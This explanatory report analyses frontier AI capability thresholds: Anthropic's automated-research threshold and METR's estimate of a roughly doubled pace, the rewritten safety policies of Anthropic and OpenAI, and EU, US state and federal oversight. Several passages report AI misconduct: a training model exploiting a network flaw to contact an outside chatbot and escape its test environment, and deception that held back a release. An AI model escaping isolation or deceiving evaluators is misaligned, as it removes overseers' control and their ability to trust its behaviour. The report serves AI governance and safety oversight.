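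Developers can limit this problem by deciding, when they add precautionary safeguards, what test result would let them remove the safeguards and when they will run the test. Anthropic kept the option to remove its safeguards but gave no date for a decision. Developers should also publish whether they based each rating on proof that the model had crossed the threshold or on doubt about whether it had. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity because the model broke into a well-defended browser and operating system, but rated it High in biology partly because OpenAI could not show that it was below that level. A government has much better grounds for imposing safeguards on other companies when the rating is based on proof.

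## How has the threshold for automated AI research worked in practice?

Automated AI research fits the Oxford memo's last resort better than any other danger that developers track. A system that did the work of an AI company's researchers would cause harm only through the models it helped to build, which might arrive too quickly for anyone to test them properly or prepare defences. Nobody can list in advance what those models could do, let alone estimate the damage. But the ability to do AI research is easy to describe, because AI companies already employ people who do it and measure how fast their models improve.

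Anthropic is concerned about any field in which rapid progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it assesses only AI research for now, because models are probably strongest there and their ability is easier to assess than in other fields. Faster progress in AI could also lead to all the other threats.

### From one researcher's job to the pace of a company

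Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 and has since changed its definition four times.

| Date | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research, or it can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
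| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that overall capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation |

Staff can judge whether a model could do an entry-level job by comparing it with a junior colleague. The pace of progress is an effect of a model's ability, and is a property of a company rather than a model. Measuring the pace would show if a model passed every research test without speeding anything up, but a change of pace takes months to confirm.

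Under the July text, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, so a forecast is enough. The new pace must be twice what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic also decided in July that a steady or slowing pace would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose that easy discoveries run out and unaided progress falls to half its normal pace, but AI doubles it back to normal. The company has not crossed the threshold, although half of its progress depends on AI. This rule makes sense if the danger comes from the speed of progress. However, if the slowdown were temporary, the pace could double without any improvement in what the models can do.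 Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Why doubled progress means 81-fold growth

In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much training computation and methods that use it three times as efficiently. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows

3 × 3 = 9-fold

Doubled progress fits two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold

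The gains multiply, so doubling the pace squares the year's growth.

AI that automates research mainly improves methods. If computation still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold gain. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years' worth, and research on methods has to go three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for a range of two to three times. Cotra, who works at METR, then uses a simple economic model in which labour and computation for experiments matter equally:

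speed of research = √(labour × computation for experiments)

Without more computing power for experiments, tripling the speed of research takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI now has to multiply researchers' labour by about ten to keep progress at double its old pace.

The model also shows why the April clarification matters. If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, research on methods goes √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. In the policy's example, half of normal progress comes from computation, so the overall pace rises to just

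(1 + 1.4) ÷ 2 = 1.2 times normal

A company could therefore reach the threshold on one reading of the February text and be far below it on the other.

### Tests, surveys and lines of code

Anthropic's tests of research ability stopped being useful early, because its models passed most of them. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its risk report that month relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

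METR criticised this evidence in May. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey had several faults:

- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%.
- The survey's title and wording told employees that it would help to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
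- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, which could push the result downwards. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.
- One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's argument that a model unable to automate entry-level research could not pose this risk. METR argued that progress might accelerate enormously if AI could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, even if people still chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be the first dangerous field to be automated, which it thought likely.

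METR nonetheless agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. The survey's conclusion was right, but the survey alone was not enough evidence for it.

Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work are no more reliable. The median estimate among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 was twofold, according to *wunan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A later figure, for Claude Mythos, was fourfold, and by November 2026 staff were informally reporting about twelvefold. In Cotra's model, without allowing for discoveries getting harder, these would imply an overall pace of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2 times normal. The last figure is close to what METR measured that autumn, but the agreement may be partly luck, because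 an earlier METR trial found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* dismisses the fourfold survey figure as mostly "capturing vibes" and urges companies to publish the reasoning that links such figures to overall progress, or to let outsiders review it privately.

Anthropic also counted code and found that its contributors added eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line is as useful as before. Some colleagues disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Even if the assumptions hold, doubling output would far less than double progress.

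### What METR measured in November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

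METR also made its own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's data on test scores, training computation, staffing and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimate.

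| Estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main calculation, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main interval includes the threshold of two, so the measurement neither shows nor rules out a doubling. Under Anthropic's earlier rule, which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to avoid safeguards, that uncertainty would have been enough reason to act. The July text has no such rule, but it lets Anthropic act on its expectations. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

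The scores cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far they apply to open-ended work. Anthropic's models also do so well on many of the benchmarks that further improvement is hard to measure. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of how quickly methods are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this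 conflict had reviewed that person's work. These are good reasons to trust METR's honesty, but outsiders still can't repeat its analysis.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, because the threshold is meant to warn of accelerating progress and publishing the evidence might accelerate it further. Anthropic could instead show the unredacted version to a trusted body. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should demand it.

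### A threshold met by forecast

On 2 November, before METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The version filed a week earlier had no such warning, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

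A day earlier, in documents accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

A company about to sell shares may also benefit from telling investors that its models will soon speed up their own development. TechCrunch raised this possibility, noting that such filings are both disclosure and marketing. METR had no shares to sell and its estimate was about the same, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was exaggerating.

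The policy links several measures to the threshold. Anthropic plans to:

- research ways to protect its models against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep complete records of important AI development work and have AI search them for problems
- test its models systematically for dangerous behaviour
- become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses
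- publish risk reports on this work, with at least one independent reviewer

Anthropic had launched the security research by April, seven months before it announced that it had met the threshold. It makes sense to start such work based on a forecast, because the work takes a long time and remains useful if the forecast proves wrong. But only testing a particular model can provide evidence that it is not sabotaging research.

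It is also unclear whether a forecast triggers every duty in the policy. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, the company declared that the threshold had been met but did not say that any existing model had crossed it. Read literally, the policy could mean that the review requirement does not yet apply, although METR had already reviewed the August report's section on automated research.

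Meeting the threshold also does not automatically stop development. Anthropic commits to a delay if it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if the competitors it has to catch up with all have strong safeguards. The condition about a lead covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast can satisfy part of it. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with a High rating for self-improvement, made such evidence harder to find.

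By 19 November Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report described in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic had warned investors that it might rewrite the policy, but on 2 December it still listed the July version as current.

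### OpenAI's levels for self-improvement

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels for automated AI research. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

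Anthropic's threshold lies somewhere between these levels. A good assistant for every researcher need not double progress, because computation for experiments may hold them back. A fivefold pace is far beyond a doubling. If a normal year brings 9-fold growth in effective compute, a full year at five times the pace would bring

9⁵ = 59,049-fold growth

The comparison is loose because OpenAI measures the time between model generations rather than growth in effective compute. But it shows that a company could progress at two, three or four times its old pace without meeting OpenAI's speed criterion. Waiting for confirmation is also riskier at five times the normal pace, because three months would then bring 15 months of ordinary progress.

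OpenAI's promised halt at the Critical level is a stronger response than Anthropic's measures, which mostly allow work to continue. OpenAI's test of a model's research ability could give earlier warning than its test of speed, if anyone can design a reliable one. Anthropic has used tests that its models soon passed, which suggests that designing a reliable test will be difficult.

### Is AI responsible for the faster pace?

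A company's models can improve faster because it has bought more computers or hired more people. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Its tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. If that share applies to the measured 1.9, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to about

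1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times normal

which is short of a doubling. The policy doesn't require AI to account for the whole increase, however. It is enough that automation could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of it, and METR's estimate meets that condition easily.

The 80% figure is still the weakest part of the evidence, because METR calls it substantially uncertain and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Growth in training computation is only one possible cause. In Cotra's model, computation for experiments matters as much as labour, so a company could speed up its research by running more experiments with the same staff and AI.

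The causes also affect each other. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computation. AI would then speed up progress through sales as well as research. Anthropic's definition treats extra computation as a separate cause, which is right for a threshold on automated research but leaves out part of the process that speeds up progress.

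METR's estimate for all developers is lower, which raises a different doubt about the 1.9 figure. One possible explanation METR gives is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration is a measurement error. Another is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to take the 1.9 more seriously.

An experiment could separate the causes better than past records can. Anthropic could withhold its newest models from randomly chosen research projects for a month, give every project the same computation and staff, and compare the results. This would replace employees' guesses with a measured effect, though it would not measure the pace of the whole company, since projects build on each other. Some projects would progress more slowly, but that is a small sacrifice for evidence about whether the company's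 progress is becoming dangerous.

### Did the warning come early enough?

METR's comparison puts the start of the faster pace in October 2025, and Anthropic announced 13 months later that it had met the threshold. After a year at double speed, models would already be a year ahead of where the earlier pace would have put them. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had once noticed such an acceleration only after it happened.

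Some delay is unavoidable, because nobody can tell a faster trend from one unusually good model until more models follow. Outsiders face a longer delay because they see only public models. Mowshowitz points out that from those alone, one could argue that progress had made a single large jump but was otherwise no faster. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

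The warning came before any known catastrophe, and METR considered the risk from July's models low. Whether it came early enough depends on how fast AI research accelerates from here. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz warns that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. The extrapolation could easily fail, but a company that waited to find out would have little time left to secure its models against hostile states.

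A lower threshold would have given more time. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards. By its own private estimate, Anthropic would have crossed a threshold of 1.5 times the normal pace by August, three months before the November announcement. METR recommended in May that Anthropic track how quickly its methods become more efficient and how much it spends on research, since these may change before test scores do. That autumn, Anthropic showed METR estimates of progress in methods but would not let METR publish them. It did let METR publish the overall estimate of 1.9, so Anthropic could regularly publish updates to that figure without revealing how it trains its models.

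## Who sets the thresholds, and what keeps them from being moved?

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for automated AI research, changed the definition four times and decided for itself when the threshold had been met. Other developers have the same freedom under their own policies. Regulators in Europe and California now supervise those policies, and New York's will do so from January 2027, but all of them let developers choose the thresholds.

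### The cost of crossing

A developer pays for its own safeguards, while most of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people. It can put off the expense by defining a tier so that few models qualify, by testing too weakly to find the relevant ability, or by being late to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. Even honest staff who want to release a model may prefer the more convenient reading of an ambiguous definition.

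The probability rule for adding safeguards gives an idea of how large the effect could be. If a missed danger is 11 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, a developer should act once the chance that a model has crossed is above 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. Suppose that the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss. To the company, a missed danger is then just 1.1 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, and self-interest favours waiting until the chance is above

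1 ÷ (1 + 1.1) ≈ 48%

The one-tenth share is invented, and lawsuits or a damaged reputation could raise it. But the gap between 8% and 48% is wide enough that a company could easily act in ways it considers reasonable and everyone else considers bad.

Competition makes the incentive stronger. If two companies have equally capable models and criminals will use whichever is unprotected, safeguards on one model prevent little harm until the other company adds them too, so each has a reason to wait. This argument is stronger for misuse than for harm caused by a company's own systems. OpenAI, for example, could have prevented the Hugging Face breach without help from its competitors.

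Developers don't always give in to these incentives. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 tightened their safeguards before anyone had proved that a threshold had been crossed.

### Anthropic replaces its safety levels

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, and planned two levels ahead of its current models. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

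Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, changed most of this:

- Anthropic now specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability. The fourth safety level, which it had never clearly defined, is gone.
- It removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.
- Protecting the weights against theft by a hostile state became a recommendation to the whole industry.
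- So did giving a "strong argument", at certain thresholds, that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic had previously committed to make such a case itself once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

Anthropic still commits to maintaining its existing protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyberattacks, which it had only been assessing. It gave no explanation, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The hacking incidents that summer, which involved both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, were not catastrophic, but they make the removal of cyberattacks look premature.

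Anthropic's main reason was its belief that a developer that stops while others carry on loses its ability to do safety research and leaves the lead to less responsible companies. Some of the higher safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND finding that the highest standard of protection for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its upper levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

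Anthropic also acknowledged that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The pause had always been conditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any competitor that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to be binding. OpenAI added its own provision about less careful competitors in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025.

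### Was the change justified?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options: pause as promised, keep the promise but use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Pausing would have meant falling behind. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They consider the third option the most honest.

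Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal to governments, and they doubt that governments would react the same way to a report in which Anthropic admits high risk. They add that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness. If Anthropic believes that only regulation can solve a collective problem, they argue, it should campaign harder for regulation. They also suggest modest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

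Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months in place of the pause. The reports explain why it went ahead with development and release, and cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

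Events later in 2026 offer some support for Anthropic's argument about incentives. In November the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on a forecast and before outside measurements could settle the question. Under the new policy, that declaration mainly committed it to goals it was already pursuing. A company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold when the consequences are small, though the impending share sale gave Anthropic another reason to disclose. But such a threshold does little to restrain the company. It mainly warns others, who must be willing and able to act.

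### OpenAI's unfinished replacement

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. By 18 August, it had decided that the framework was too narrow because of the Hugging Face breach and the first evidence about Astra's hacking ability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework, while *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Axios and Constantin, 2026) called this a rewrite.

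The old framework had no safeguard standard for its Critical levels, so OpenAI had to work out many of the details in August 2026, when it was already developing a possibly Critical model and had a release to prepare.

The August changes include a new kind of capability threshold, which is set by an existing model. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff can compare a new system with Sol directly instead of deciding whether it could cause a particular harm. The threshold also covers ordinary research. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had run without this monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin's report of a briefing by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Comparing models with Sol would not fully prevent a repeat, since staff can underestimate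 a model in that comparison too.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete successor to the framework by early December, but it has published parts of one. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

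OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once staff or customers use the model, its alignment matters more. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

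These reviews could catch problems that capability levels miss, such as the deception that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. But they also give the company more to judge, because it has to decide how much evidence of good behaviour is enough. OpenAI has also kept its High and Critical levels and used them to rate its September and November models.

The company also makes the final decision itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

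An incident on 20 September tested how closely staff follow such rules. A model in training used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, they took about five times as long as the 30 minutes that the August rules allow. OpenAI then responded much more strongly, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds, but only once someone gives the order.

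### Learning or retreat?

A developer should change a threshold when it learns that the old one was badly placed. It should not change one because a model is about to cross it. The two are hard to tell apart, since developers learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it, and honest revisions will therefore often come at suspicious moments. Outsiders can look for four signs of an honest one:

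1. The developer made the change before it had results for any model near the threshold.
2. The change made some requirements stricter, or at least did not relax the one that was about to apply.
3. The developer named a finding that would justify the same change to a competitor's threshold.
4. The developer still judged the model in question by the old definition and published the result.

| Sign | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
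|---|---|---|
| Changed before a model came near | No. Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher | No. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| Requirements not relaxed | Existing safeguards kept, but the next ones relaxed | Stricter monitoring and isolation, though less than the full halt promised in 2025 |
| Finding that applies to others | Partly. Ambiguous tests affect every developer, but fear of falling behind is not a finding about risk | Yes. A model had escaped from a test environment |
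| Old definition still applied | Yes. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below it | Yes. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September |

OpenAI seems to have made its revision mostly because of what it had learned. The evidence on Anthropic's revision is mixed. Anthropic had good reasons to doubt its thresholds, but in the same month that it relied on a survey of 16 employees to show that a model had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research, it removed that threshold and its own duty to make a safety argument there. If Anthropic found the test inadequate, it could have improved the test and kept the duty.

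Britain's nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with operators who refine a calculation until the result falls below a limit. AI developers could reduce suspicion by applying stricter thresholds at once and looser ones only to models whose training had not yet begun. For the first model affected by a looser threshold, the developer would publish results under both the old and new definitions. Waiting to apply looser thresholds would delay correcting false alarms. If a laboratory trial showed that a biological threshold was too low, for example, current models would keep safeguards they did not need. This drawback is small when the safeguards are as light as Anthropic's classifiers.

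### What regulators ask for

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers set their own tiers but requires them to justify those tiers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signatories must give the office an unredacted copy of their framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model. European officials therefore have the information to challenge a revision that merely suits the developer and the power to act on it, but they still need enough expertise to recognize a weak justification.

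California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk by its outcome. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

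The law contains no capability threshold. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess their own thresholds, which may have several tiers. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also follow the published framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The risk of a penalty gives developers a reason to be truthful, but also to promise less, because a vague threshold is harder to violate.

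New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

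A legal definition of catastrophe gives every developer the same outcome to prevent, which makes thresholds easier to compare. But it doesn't specify how much capability makes that outcome too likely. A definition that counts only single incidents also ignores the combined damage from many small crimes.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal obligations from their wider promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI applies its Governance Framework to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. A company may therefore be able to weaken a promise made only in its voluntary policy without justifying the change to a regulator. Requiring companies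 to report changes to both documents would close that gap.

### Direct intervention in Washington

The US government has intervened in releases more directly than either state. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

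These interventions show that a government can overrule a developer within days, so nobody has to rely on the company to restrain itself. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without a published standard, developers can't prepare the right safeguards in advance, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competing companies alike. Officials can also move an unpublished threshold without anyone noticing.

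OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. A public evaluator would have no models to sell, though ministers who want their country's companies to stay ahead could still pressure it.

### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers can check how a company applies a threshold even when they have no say in setting it. METR did this when it said that Anthropic's "less than two" was closer to "roughly two". But Anthropic's policy requires such a review only in narrow circumstances. A third party also checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, not whether those procedures are good. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit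 Trust, which helps choose the board.

Anthropic argues that broader review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

OpenAI has begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. This access makes weak testing and late declarations easier to detect, but OpenAI still chooses the thresholds and whom to invite.

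Researchers can also compare the published policies without special access. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially without new methods. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would stop development.

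The criteria favour numerical limits, which two of the researchers, Campos and Papadatos, had already recommended in their own framework. A developer that considers such numbers unreliable would dispute some of the marks it lost. The lack of clear stopping points is harder to excuse, because without estimating any harm, a company can still name a capability at which it would stop. The scores also measure written policies, which a company can change after being scored. Scoring each revision against the same criteria would show whether and where the policy had become weaker.
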